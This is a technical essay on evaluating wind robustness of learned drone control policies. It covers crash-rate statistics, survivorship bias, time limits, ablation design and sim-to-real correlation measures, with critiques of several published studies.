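With 1.99 seconds available, all three succeed almost every time. With half a second less, their success rates differ by up to 51 points. A tester who tried only the easy setting would have reported a tie and missed learned control's large advantage in fast manoeuvres.

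If stronger wind isn't practical, a tighter position limit may be enough. Huang's position errors already separate the geometric controller from the learned policies, although the crash counts hardly do.

### Checking the headline against the table

Huang claims in the abstract that gust training "ranks first in every test column", meaning that it has the lowest crash rate among the learned policies. Some of the crash rates differ by only one flight in fifty, which is too little to support that claim. Even if we take the rates at face value, gust training does not rank first in every column.

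| Test wind | Gust-trained | Best other learned policies | Result for gust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 0% | 2% (vortices) | First |
| Gusts | 2% | 2% (vortices) | Tied for first |
| Turbulence | 2% | 0% (vortices) | Beaten |
| Vortices | 2% | 0% (vortices, large-eddy simulation) | Beaten |
| Large-eddy simulation | 2% | 0% (vortices, large-eddy simulation) | Beaten |

Gust training is the sole winner in one of the five columns. Other ways of ranking the policies don't support the claim either. By position error, gust training is again the sole winner only in still air, and two other groups are slightly more accurate in the large-eddy simulation. Across all five columns, the gust-trained networks crashed four times and the vortex-trained ones twice. Huang describes the vortex-trained and simulation-trained policies as following closely behind, but doesn't explain how a policy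 with a 0% crash rate can rank behind one with 2%.

The table doesn't show that vortex training is better either. One crash in 50 flights gives a 95% interval for the crash rate of about 0.05% to 10.6%. The default sliding-mode controller went from no failures in its first 50 test flights to 2 in 50 new ones drawn from the same distribution. A tester would need about 2,300 flights per policy to distinguish a 1% crash rate from a 2% one.

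Larger differences in the table also need care. The still-air networks crashed 18 times in 250 flights and the gust-trained ones only 4 times, a difference that would be significant if all the flights were independent. But each group has only five networks, and a single bad one with 18 crashes in its 50 flights could account for the whole still-air total. Huang's own rule is to report differences within the spread between seeds as flat, so Huang shouldn't name a winner in the abstract.

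Huang also writes that the same ranking held on the 27 g drone, but gust training can't have been first there in turbulence at 8 m/s. The policies trained in still air had the lowest crash rate in that test, 36%, and the vortex-trained ones had the highest, 58%. If each rate comes from 50 flights, the interval for this 22-point gap runs from about 3 to 41 points. That interval doesn't allow for picking the highest and lowest of five rates, or for differences between networks. The gap is therefore too uncertain to support a new ranking, even though the vortex-trained policies had the most crashes on this drone and the fewest on the other.

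The paper's practical advice is more defensible than its headline. Its results give developers of similar racing drones no evidence that expensive wind simulation is worth using. But Huang also claims that such simulation adds no robustness within the tested range. The simulation-trained networks crashed 5 times in 250 flights and the gust-trained ones 4 times, and the interval for that difference extends about 2.3 percentage points either way, even before accounting for variation between networks. A mild test with so few crashes can't rule out a useful benefit.

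### When flights end early

The geometric controller appears twice as accurate in an 8 m/s wind as in still air, with a position error of about 0.14 m instead of 0.29 m, because a rule ends a flight once the drone comes within 0.1 mm of its target. In still air, the drone soon gets that close, so most of the recorded flight is the climb from the ground, where the error is large. In wind it never does, so the flight runs to full length and the long, accurate hover lowers the average error.

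If the climb produced all of the error, the mean squared error would be inversely proportional to the length of the flight. The still-air flights would then last (0.14/0.29)², or about a quarter, of the full time. Huang notes this effect for the geometric controller. The same rule may also have shortened PID's flights in still air. If so, its 0.31 m and the learned policies' 0.31 m would come from flights of different lengths.

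PID's error of 0.87 m in wind has the opposite problem. It covers only the 0.2 seconds before the crash, so it is probably mostly the height the drone still had to climb, which makes it almost useless as a measure of PID's accuracy in wind.

Even when all flights have the same length, that length can determine which controller scores better. Kunapuli and colleagues found that their learned policy reached the target sooner but kept a small permanent error, while the geometric controller took longer but its error converged to zero. Suppose one controller averages an error of 0.5 m in the first second and 0.1 m afterwards, and another averages 0.5 m over the first two seconds and zero afterwards. In a 5-second flight, the first has the lower average error, at 0.18 m compared with 0.20 m. In a 20-second flight, the second has the lower average, at 0.05 m compared with 0.12 m. A report can avoid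 this problem by giving the time to reach the target and the error after arrival separately.

Simulators also differ in what they count as a failure. In the hover task of OmniDrones, another drone simulator, an episode ends if the drone is more than 4 m from its target or less than 0.2 m above the ground. A drone that tilts to 70° and recovers would count as a crash under Huang's rule but could continue in OmniDrones, while a dip to 0.1 m would end the episode in OmniDrones but not necessarily in Huang's test. Crash rates from the two simulators are therefore not comparable, even in identical wind.

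### Averages over the flights that survive

Developers often calculate position error only from completed flights, because a crashed drone has no meaningful error for the rest of the episode. This favours a policy that crashes in the hardest cases, since those cases are left out of its average.

Suppose A and B had these average position errors in the 100 gust-heavy cases that they both flew.

| Cases | Number | A's error | B's error |
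|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete | 35 | 0.50 m | 0.45 m |
| Only A completes | 6 | 0.80 m | crashed |
| Only B completes | 33 | crashed | 1.20 m |
| Average over completed flights | | 0.54 m | 0.81 m |

B completes more flights than A and has a smaller error in the cases that both complete. A still seems far more accurate because B's average error includes 33 difficult gusts in which A crashed.

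The first remedy is to report completion before accuracy. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* does this and excludes the errors of unfinished flights from its rankings. The report should then compare errors on the cases that both policies completed, and state how many there were. Those 35 cases are probably the easier ones, so we can't use them to judge how accurate either policy is in severe gusts.

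Giving every crash a fixed error keeps the hard cases in the average, but the average then depends heavily on the value chosen. With a penalty of 5 m, A's average becomes 3.17 m and B's 2.15 m, and the penalty makes up most of both figures. The median avoids this choice because it only requires ranking a crash as worse than any completed flight. In gusts, A's median result is a crash, while B's is a completed flight.

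### Time limits and gusts that never arrive

A time limit can end a flight before anything difficult happens. Suppose strong gusts arrive at random, on average once every 20 seconds, and each flight lasts 10 seconds. Then about 61% of flights, or e^(−10/20), will have no gust. If two policies both succeed in 95% of those flights, but one succeeds in 50% of flights with a gust and the other in 80%, their overall success rates are about 77% and 89%, so a 30-point difference in handling gusts appears as a 12-point difference overall.

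Dropping the flights without a gust can introduce another error, because it removes from a policy's record any crash that happened before the gust arrived. It is better to start every gust at a fixed time, early enough for every flight to meet it, and to count any earlier crash as a failure. The report should also state how many flights met the gust.

For the same reason, a report should give the flight time along with the crash rate. A policy that crashes in 10% of 10-second flights would crash in about 47% of one-minute flights if the risk per second stayed constant. If all the crashes happened at take-off, the rate would still be 10%.

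Flights that run out of time also need their own category. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to a common reinforcement learning library, distinguishes termination, when something in the task ends the episode, from truncation, when an outside limit cuts it short. This matters in training because a drone still hovering at the time limit would have kept earning reward. In a report, a timed-out flight may be a complete success if the task was to hover, or a failure if the task was to reach a destination. The Toyota robot failed by standing still until its time ran out, although it broke nothing.

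Average flight time is ambiguous unless the report separates completed flights from failed ones. *GustPilot* interprets shorter training episodes with the new controller than with PID as a sign of faster flight and fewer early failures, but they could also mean earlier crashes. The new controller's higher rewards support the paper's interpretation, though separate counts of completed and failed episodes would show whether it is correct.

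### Policies that score well by being cautious

If success means only that the drone didn't crash, a policy that never takes off scores 100%. A policy that does fly can also raise its score by being cautious, for example by flying slowly, waiting for the wind to drop, or landing at the first sign of a gust.

In the task from Genesis' *Training a drone hover policy with RL*, a tutorial for another simulator, a policy's speed can affect its crash rate. Each episode lasts up to 15 seconds, and the drone gets a new target whenever it comes within 0.1 m of the current one, so a fast policy attempts more manoeuvres than a slow one. If each manoeuvre carries a 1% risk of a crash, a policy that attempts ten per episode will crash in about 10% of episodes and a policy that attempts three will crash in about 3%, even though both are equally safe per manoeuvre.

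Suppose that the drone company tests a cautious policy, E, on flights to an inspection point in gust-heavy wind, and that all of B's failures on those flights are crashes.

| Policy | Completed | Timed out safely | Crashed | Flights without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 68 | 0 | 32 | 68% |
| E | 40 | 55 | 5 | 95% |

E's crash-free rate is 27 points higher than B's, but its completion rate is 28 points lower. An operator may still prefer E. If a crash costs $2,000 and a safe time-out costs $100, failures cost $64,000 per 100 flights with B and $15,500 with E. B's 28 additional completed flights would have to be worth about $1,730 each to make up the difference.

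A developer who wants to claim that E controls the drone better in gusts needs another test, in which both policies fly the same route at the same speed and cannot wait or land. If E then crashes as often as B, its advantage comes from avoiding difficult flying, and a simple rule that kept B on the ground in strong wind might achieve the same.

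## Does anything explain why the policy does better in gusts?

B's 26-point lead over the old policy in gusts would be more believable if the company could explain it. Suppose the developers say that B estimates the wind from the drone's own motion and tilts into the wind before the drone drifts. If so, the gain should grow as the wind gets stronger. It should vanish in still air, where there is no wind to estimate, and in wind too strong for the drone to fly in. Disabling the estimate should also remove the gain. A lucky test or a mild set of gusts would be unlikely to produce all of these results.

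A plausible explanation can't replace a measured gain. Huang found no clear benefit from training in realistic wind, although one might expect it to teach a policy to handle such wind. There is no sign of a benefit in the motor commands either. Between 0.3 and 10 Hz, the large-eddy simulation had up to 100 times as much power as the simpler turbulence. Yet in each of these winds, the thrust variations of all five groups of policies stayed within a factor of about two of each other at every frequency. The policies seem to have learned much the same reactions whichever wind they trained in.

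### A gain that grows with the wind

Tasim and Sun, in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, tested a wind estimate of this kind in simulation. Their drone weighs 2.59 kg and has no wind sensor. One network estimates the mean wind from the drone's recent motion and control commands, which depend on the wind because the drone has to tilt against it. Averaged over a level flight, the estimate is off by about 0.4 m/s. A second network, the policy, receives the estimate along with the drone's state and adds a correction to the commands of a conventional PD controller, which is PID without the integral term (the response to accumulated error). The PD controller alone is the baseline.

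The policy and the baseline flew 225 matched episodes, covering five flight paths, five mean wind speeds, three turbulence intensities and three random seeds. The policy had the smaller position error in every episode. Its average error was 0.68 m against the baseline's 1.32 m, a reduction of 48% (interval 43 to 52%). In the table, "wind-blind" is the same policy with its two wind inputs set to zero. Comparing it with the baseline and then with the full policy separates the gain from learned control without wind information from the gain due to the wind estimate.

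| Mean wind | Baseline error | Wind-blind policy | Full policy | Total reduction | Gain without estimate | Gain from estimate | Estimate's share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.650 m | 0.562 m | 0.508 m | 21.8% | 0.088 m | 0.054 m | 38% |
| 6 m/s | 0.745 m | 0.663 m | 0.531 m | 28.7% | 0.082 m | 0.132 m | 62% |
| 8 m/s | 0.962 m | 0.836 m | 0.594 m | 38.3% | 0.126 m | 0.242 m | 66% |
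| 10 m/s | 1.477 m | 1.182 m | 0.758 m | 48.7% | 0.295 m | 0.424 m | 59% |
| 12 m/s | 2.743 m | 1.679 m | 1.031 m | 62.4% | 1.064 m | 0.648 m | 38% |
| All | 1.315 m | 0.985 m | 0.684 m | 48.0% | 0.330 m | 0.301 m | 48% |

Tasim and Sun write in their abstract that the estimate's share of the gain rises with wind speed, towards about half. In these flights, the share peaks at 8 m/s and falls back to 38% by 12 m/s. But the share also depends on how much the policy gains without the estimate, and that gain more than tripled between 10 and 12 m/s, so the fall is not evidence against the explanation. The estimate's own contribution grows with each increase in wind speed, from 0.05 m to 0.65 m, or from 10% to 39% of the wind-blind policy's error.

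The estimate's contribution also grows roughly as expected. In this simulator the wind force is proportional to the square of the relative wind speed, so tripling the wind speed should multiply the force by about nine, and the estimate's contribution grows by a factor of twelve.

The benefit also disappears where a wind estimate should not help. In 144 further flights that climbed to 600 m, the estimate reduced the horizontal error by 0.24 m at a mean wind of 9 m/s and by less than 0.03 m at 5 m/s. At 3 m/s, the error was 0.01 m larger with the estimate, which is effectively no benefit. The policy's vertical error was 25% smaller than the baseline's, but none of that reduction came from the estimate, which covers only horizontal wind. If the extra inputs had made the network a better controller in general, they should have reduced the vertical error too.

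However, all of this is mainly evidence about steady wind. The estimator learned to predict the mean wind without turbulence, and a filter with a three-second time constant smooths its output. The policy can use this estimate to recognize a steady 12 m/s westerly, but hardly the start of a one-second gust. At low wind speeds, the policy's lead over the baseline was nearly the same at all three turbulence intensities. At 12 m/s, the lead rose with turbulence from 56% to 68%, but Tasim and Sun don't report how much of that increase came from the estimate and how much from the rest of the policy.

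### What the wind-blind test removes

Setting both wind inputs to zero removes the wind information and also gives the policy a false reading of still air. The policy for level flight trained only in mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s, so the wind-blind policy at 12 m/s is acting on an error it would rarely if ever have encountered in training. That error grows with wind speed, so some of the growth in the table could come from the false reading rather than from the missing information.

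A policy trained without the wind inputs might have done better than the wind-blind one. It would still observe the position error and its own previous correction, so it could learn to keep increasing the correction while the error lasts. The integral term of a PID controller removes a steady offset this way. A policy that always has a wind estimate benefits less from learning this.

Tasim and Sun kept the network's parameters fixed to isolate what the estimator contributes to the finished system, since two separately trained policies could differ by luck. The result shows how much this particular network relies on its estimate. It probably overstates how much a developer would gain by adding a wind estimate to a policy, though Tasim and Sun call it conservative.

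The same problem is known from research on how neural networks use their inputs. An ablation test removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that setting an input to zero can create a case the network never saw in training, so the input's apparent importance may reflect behaviour on nonsensical inputs. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes a similar warning that, without retraining, performance may drop because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

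Retraining isn't always necessary. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compares two image classifiers with versions retrained on images with half their patches removed. Retraining mattered for a convolutional network, which needed the missing patches blacked out, but not for a vision transformer, which can take an image without them. The drone policy is a simple network with 23 fixed inputs and can't leave any out, so the safer test is to retrain it without the wind inputs, using several seeds for each version.

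The total gain over the baseline depends on the choice of baseline, though not on the zeros. In a steady wind, a drone with a PD controller settles where the corrective force balances the wind, so stronger wind leaves it farther from its target. Between 4 and 12 m/s, the baseline's error quadrupled while the full policy's doubled. A tuned PID controller would remove much of the steady offset, so comparing the policy with one would better test whether the drone needs a wind estimate.

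The results at 13 to 15 m/s, beyond the policy's training range, call for more caution. The policy's average error was 75% smaller than the baseline's, but much of that gap comes from the few flights in which the baseline lost the drone. The simulator also caps the horizontal wind at 20 m/s, which cuts off the strongest gusts. The cap can't explain why the baseline failed, because it made the wind milder for both controllers. But the policy's error might not have stayed below 4 m without the cap.

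The cap may also have made the three test speeds more alike than their nominal values. Wind in the simulator gets stronger with height, and in one of the published flights a nominal 6 m/s was about 9.6 m/s at the drone's altitude. At the same ratio, a nominal 13 m/s would be 20.8 m/s, which is above the cap. Tasim and Sun give no wind-blind results for these speeds, so the test provides no further evidence about the role of the estimate.

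Ablation results also need a separate figure for each disturbance. The method in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) keeps adapting to disturbances during flight. On a real drone, switching off this adaptation raised the position error from 6.4 to 14.4 cm on a path that repeatedly passed 7 cm above a box, where the rotors' airflow disturbs the drone. In wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, it raised the error only from 8.8 to 10.8 cm. Reporting only the result from the box test would greatly exaggerate how much the adaptation helps in wind.

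### Does the policy respond to the wind?

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, studied drones that have to fly between obstacles in wind. Their system estimates the acceleration that the wind gives the drone and uses the estimate in two ways. It subtracts the estimate from the commanded acceleration so that the motors counteract the wind, which Tang and colleagues call compensation. It also passes the estimate to the policy, which can then choose a different route. During training, the policy pays a penalty if the drone has too little space on the side towards which the wind is pushing it:

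penalty = [a · max(0, 0.3a + 0.5 − d)]²

Here a is the estimated wind acceleration in m/s², and d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle in that direction. At 2 m/s², the drone needs 1.1 m of space to avoid the penalty. If it has only 0.8 m, the penalty is 0.36.

Tang and colleagues tested the system in constant, turbulent, gusty and mixed wind at several speeds, with 50 simulated flights in each of 12 windy settings. It succeeded more often than a version with compensation alone in all 12, by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Fifty flights are too few to establish a gain of that size in any single setting, because 40 successes in 50 flights have a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 89%. Across all 12 settings, each version has 600 flights. If success rates are near 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 4 to 13 points, ignoring differences between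 training runs. The average doesn't show whether the gain grows with wind speed or is larger in gusts than in constant wind.

Tang and colleagues trained every version in their ablations separately, with five seeds each, which avoids the problem with zeroed inputs. They compared how often the drones reached their goal during training. Compensation helped. Also giving the policy the wind estimate could plausibly have improved its flying, but it made no marked difference unless the penalty was present too. Even with the penalty, there was little gain if the part of the network that processes the estimate started from random values. Success rose clearly only when training included the penalty and that part started with no influence on the policy, then gained influence gradually.

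The strongest evidence that the policy responds to the wind comes from a test in which Tang and colleagues kept the obstacles, start and goal the same but reversed a steady 7.5 m/s crosswind. Each version flew 20 times in each wind direction. The full system succeeded in all 40 flights, while the version with compensation alone succeeded in 12 of 20 in one direction and none in the other. When the wind reversed, the full system's paths moved to the opposite side of the central obstacles. A policy that had only learned to keep its distance from everything might also have avoided collisions, but it would not be expected to change sides. The test used a single layout and a constant wind, so it is weak evidence about how much this response helps in gusts.

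In indoor flights with fans, the full system succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the version with compensation alone succeeded in 13 of 20. If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

Developers can often find an explanation that fits results they have already seen, so a prediction made before the test is better evidence. In the *LIBERO-MAX* results, X-VLA did better when the camera moved partway through a task than when the view was different from the start, apparently because of the progress it had already made. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this explanation on ten robot-arm policies. Changes to what the robot sees, such as a moved camera or new lighting, lowered success by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were present from the start of the instruction.

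If the benefit comes from earlier progress, it should disappear when the robot is sent back to where it was at the start of the instruction. Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to that point but left the changed scene as it was, and success fell for all ten policies. A stricter prediction, set in advance, was that the rewound robot would do about as well as one that had faced the change from the start. This held for only three policies. A later check suggested that most of the remaining gap came from the time lost in rewinding, but the check was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests. The results support earlier progress as a cause of the benefit but don't prove that it is the only one.

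### What the failures look like

Success rates can't show whether a policy noticed a disturbance or tried to respond to it, as *LIBERO-MAX* acknowledges. Recording how a policy fails can help. *GustPilot* counts missed gates, gate collisions and completed flights separately for its new low-level controller and the default PID. Without wind, the new controller completed 10 of 10 flights and PID completed 9 of 10. With four fans, the new controller completed 10 and PID completed none. In the hardest test, with a moving fan and a moving gate, PID failed every flight at normal speed, so the experimenters tried it with speed commands reduced by 35%. They concluded that PID had too little capacity to correct for wind while following fast commands. This explanation is plausible, but slower flight makes gates easier in any conditions, and they did not test the new controller at the reduced speed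 for comparison.

Two disturbances can cause the same loss of success in different ways. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first step that a robot failed to complete in long household tasks. A moderate change of camera angle and a mild blur each lowered success by 18.8 percentage points. Among the attempts that succeeded in clean conditions but failed under the disturbance, 19.0% failed at the first step with the moved camera and 36.4% with the blur. Chance could easily explain this difference, because the test had only 80 pairs of attempts per disturbance and the percentages fit counts of 4 in 21 and 8 in 22. The result is therefore only weak evidence that blur stops the robot from getting started while a moved camera causes trouble later.

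In the drone example, suppose policy A's developers say that it flies better because it filters its sensor readings more heavily. Filtering reduces noise, which should reduce drifting in calm air, but it also delays the policy's reactions, so it has no obvious advantage in gusts. To check this, the company could separate the drones that drifted slowly out of position from those that failed in some other way, such as being blown off course.

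| Policy | Calm: drifted | Calm: other | Gust-heavy: drifted | Gust-heavy: blown off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 60 | 10 | 6 | 52 |
| A | 12 | 9 | 2 | 57 |
| B | 47 | 9 | 5 | 27 |

These counts would support the view that A improves on O only in calm air. A has 48 fewer drift failures than O in calm air, but it is blown off course at least as often in gusts. B's improvement in gusts comes almost entirely from flights where the wind would have blown O off course. Ablations could strengthen both conclusions. If the company retrained A with the old filter, A's success rate should fall from 97% to about 90% in calm air and stay near 41% in gusts. If it retrained B without the wind estimate, B should lose most of its lead in gusts and very little in calm air.

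O fails more often in stronger wind, so a policy that prevented the same share of O's failures in every condition would have a larger lead in gusts even with no special ability there. If that share were 20%, the policy would lead O by 2 points in calm air, 4 in moderate wind and about 12 in gusts. A prevents failures only in calm air. B prevents 20% of failures in calm air and moderate wind and 45% in gusts, so the wind estimate has to explain only the part of B's 26-point gust lead beyond those 12 points.

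A failed 57 times from being blown off course, compared with 52, a difference small enough to be chance. If more flights confirmed the increase, the filter's delay would be the first cause to check. The developers could test it by flying A through the same gusts with the filter at several strengths.

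## Does a gain in simulated gusts carry over to the real machine?

Suppose all the drone results so far came from a simulator. A policy trained there adapts to whatever the simulator computes, including its mistakes. Many mistakes change every policy's score by a similar amount and so have little effect on a comparison, but those that help one policy more than another can make the comparison misleading.

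### What a simulator can get wrong about a gust

A real motor needs time to reach the speed that the policy commands. Simulators usually model this as a first-order lag:

T · dν/dt = ν_commanded − ν

where ν is the motor's speed and T is its time constant. In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), the simulated motor completes 98% of a change in 0.15 seconds, so T is about 0.04 seconds. A policy that acts thirty times a second then sends its next command when the motor has made only about 59% of the previous change. The paper includes the lag so that the policy can't learn to exploit motors that respond instantly. *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022) notes that related work often leaves motor dynamics out, but finds an accurate motor model crucial for flying the real drone.

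A drone's available thrust falls as its battery drains. Suppose the simulated drone can always produce 2.0 times the thrust it needs to hover, while the real one manages only 1.6 times near the end of a flight. A policy that leans 55° into a gust needs 1.74 times the hovering thrust to keep its height, so it succeeds in the simulator, but the real drone sinks when its battery is low. A policy that leans only 45° needs 1.41 times, which the real drone can still produce. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) measured this loss of thrust by hanging increasing weights on a hovering drone and recording voltage and throttle from full charge until the battery was empty.

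Sensor readings also arrive late. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one small network to fly many different quadrotors by inferring each drone's properties from its recent motion. Some of their real drones bobbed slowly up and down, which they could reproduce in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. B's developers say it estimates the wind from the drone's motion, so it may depend on timing in a similar way. A simulator without delay could then overstate B's success more than A's.

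Finally, the simulator may apply the wind to the body too simply. The RAPTOR simulator models wind as a random outside force that can push the drone sideways but exerts no torque, so it never tips the drone over directly. Such a test can't show which of two policies recovers better from being tipped.

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) found that policies that command total thrust and rotation rates transferred more robustly than policies that set the thrust of each rotor. With rotation-rate commands, a low-level controller measures the actual rotation and corrects it, which can reduce the effect of some simulator errors. If A commanded rotation rates and B set the thrust of each rotor, B could lose part of its lead on the real drone for this reason alone. Eschmann and colleagues are more optimistic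 about direct motor control. Their policy, which uses it, flew ten real quadrotors, and they found that delays and other details of the flight software mattered more than errors in the drone's physical parameters.

### Success rate, ranking and gap

A simulation can support a claim about how often a policy will succeed, about which policy is better, or about how much better it is in gusts. It can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose the company flew A and B many times on real drones and got these success rates:

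| | A, calm | B, calm | A, gusts | B, gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 97% | 92% | 41% | 68% |
| Real drone | 90% | 85% | 25% | 40% |

The simulated success rates are all too high, so an operator who used them to budget for crashes would set aside too little money. The simulator ranks the policies correctly in both conditions, which is enough for someone choosing a policy for a windy site. But B's lead in gusts is 15 points on the real machine, compared with 27 in simulation, and the interaction is 20 points, compared with 32. The developer can still claim that B is more robust than A, but by a much smaller margin than in simulation.

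A common check on the success rates is the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses it for surgical robots. For policies A and B it is 14.5 points, but that average combines 7 points in calm air with 22 in gusts. A bias that was the same for both policies would not change the gap between them. In gusts, however, the simulator overstates A's success by 16 points and B's by 28, so B's lead shrinks by 12 points on the real machine.

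### Correlation and rank violation

Studies that compare a simulator with reality usually report two other numbers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

where x_i and y_i are the simulated and real success rates of policy i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

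MMRV = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j (|y_i − y_j| · v_ij)

Here v_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, we take the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy it is wrongly ordered against, then average those gaps over all n policies. The result is zero if the simulator orders every pair correctly.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Largest gap in a wrong order |
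|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 68% | 60% | 6 points |
| 4 | 72% | 54% | 6 points |

The correlation is 0.98, mostly because the simulator separates the weak policies from the strong ones. But the simulator ranks the two best policies in the wrong order, so a company that trusted it would choose policy 4, whose real success rate is 6 points lower than the best policy's. The MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.06 + 0.06)/4 = 0.03.

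The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the policies, is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the simulator had swapped policies 1 and 2 instead, although their real gap is 20 points. The MMRV would then rise to 0.10. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the MMRV to distinguish such cases. None of these measures shows whether the simulated gaps are the right size. If a simulator halved every success rate, it would also halve every gap, yet both correlations would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0.

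All three are unreliable with few policies. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 1.00 between simulated success and ratings from real tests, but for only four policies. A random ordering of four policies would match the real ranking one time in 24. *H2RBench* (2026) pools the results of its four methods across tasks, which gives 16 pairs of simulated and real results to correlate. However, a simulator that reproduced only which tasks are hard could still get a high pooled correlation, so the benchmark also calculates MMRV within each task.

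A simulator can also be reliable for one kind of shift and useless for another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the rankings of five robot-arm policies in three simulators with their ranking on a real robot. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Simulator | Changed appearance | Moved objects | Reworded instruction | New objects |
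|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not available |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranks the policies in the same order as real tests when the instruction changes, but when the scene's appearance changes, it ranks the policy that did best in real tests fourth. The real ranking is uncertain, since each policy made only five real attempts at each task under each kind of shift. Still, a drone simulator validated in calm air may not be accurate in gusts.

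The study also checked which shifts do the most damage. On the real robot, new objects hurt performance most and moved objects came second. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena moved objects were by far the most damaging. This check compares the pattern of losses and not their size, because it rescales each policy's losses from 0 for the mildest shift to 1 for the worst.

### A video model as the simulator

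In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind replaced the physics simulator with a video generator. They trained the video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it could generate the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then score the video as a success or failure.

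The team first tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in familiar scenes, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation, and the simulator ranked the versions accurately. But it underestimated their success rates, so the results supported a claim about ranking but not about absolute success.

For the shifted tests, the team used an image editor to change the first camera image, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The four shifts were a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large one, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the background more, and the new object the most. The real results broadly matched this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV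 of 0.06. If the calculation used only these four shifts, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The MMRV is consistent with the simulator misordering one pair of shifts whose real results differed by 12 points.

The team then compared five policies under each shift. The predictions were better for backgrounds and distractions than for new objects, where every policy had a low success rate (a floor effect). The study includes more than 1,600 real trials. If each of the eight versions attempted each familiar combination once, roughly 960 trials remain for this comparison, or 48 per policy and shift if the team divided them evenly. With 48 trials each, a gap between two policies that succeed about 10% of the time would have to be about 12 points to be significant. Real gaps among such weak policies are probably smaller, so even a perfect simulator might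 seem to rank them badly.

The result is encouraging for shifts that a camera can see, but it is weak evidence about gusts because none of the four shifts changes how the robot moves in response to a command.

### Tests in real wind

*GustPilot* compares a new low-level controller with the default PID controller on a real 50 g drone. Each controller made ten flights through gates in each of four settings, 80 flights in all.

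| Setting | New controller completed | PID completed | Recorded airspeed, new / PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | none |
| Four fixed fans | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.44 m/s / not given |
| One fan moved by hand | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3.5 / 1.67 m/s |
| Moving fan and moving gate | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.8 / 1.32 m/s (slower PID run) |

The new controller completed 39 of its 40 flights and PID completed 15. The paper's headline figures, 94.6% and 36.0%, are averages of a score that combines completed flights, gates passed and gates passed without contact. (The four PID scores in the paper's table average 36.8%.) A controller scores zero in any setting where it completes no flights. PID therefore scored zero with the four fixed fans, where it would otherwise have scored 44%.

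The test includes flights without wind, so readers can estimate the interaction, which is how much the new controller's lead changes when wind is added. The lead grows from 10 points without wind to 100 points with four fans, an interaction of 90 points. The lower bound of an interval suited to such small counts is 40 points. This is good evidence that the new system copes better with that wind than the default one, but it is less clear that the low-level controller explains the whole gap. The paper describes both systems as using the same navigation policy, but it also shows separate training runs with each controller. If the two systems flew with separately trained policies, training could account for some of the difference.

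The wind speeds also need checking. The fans can blow at up to 7 m/s, but the highest airspeed recorded in the flights was 3.5 m/s. By the drag formula in GustPilot's training simulator, a 7 m/s wind pushes a hovering drone with a force equal to about 73% of its weight, compared with only 18% at 3.5 m/s. In the tests with the hand-moved fan, the recorded wind was also about twice as fast for the new controller as for PID. PID had the easier conditions, so the difference in wind can't explain its lower completion rate, but a similar difference could favour the new controller in another test.

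In RAPTOR, Eschmann and colleagues blew a strong fan at their drones, rested a tool on one in flight, and hit another from below so hard that it tilted more than 90° before recovering. Outdoors, they flew in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts up to 10 m/s and saw no instability. These tests are demonstrations, since the paper gives no success rates for them and no results for a rival policy in the same conditions. One filmed recovery shows that the drone can recover, but even if it was the only attempt, it is compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 2.5%.

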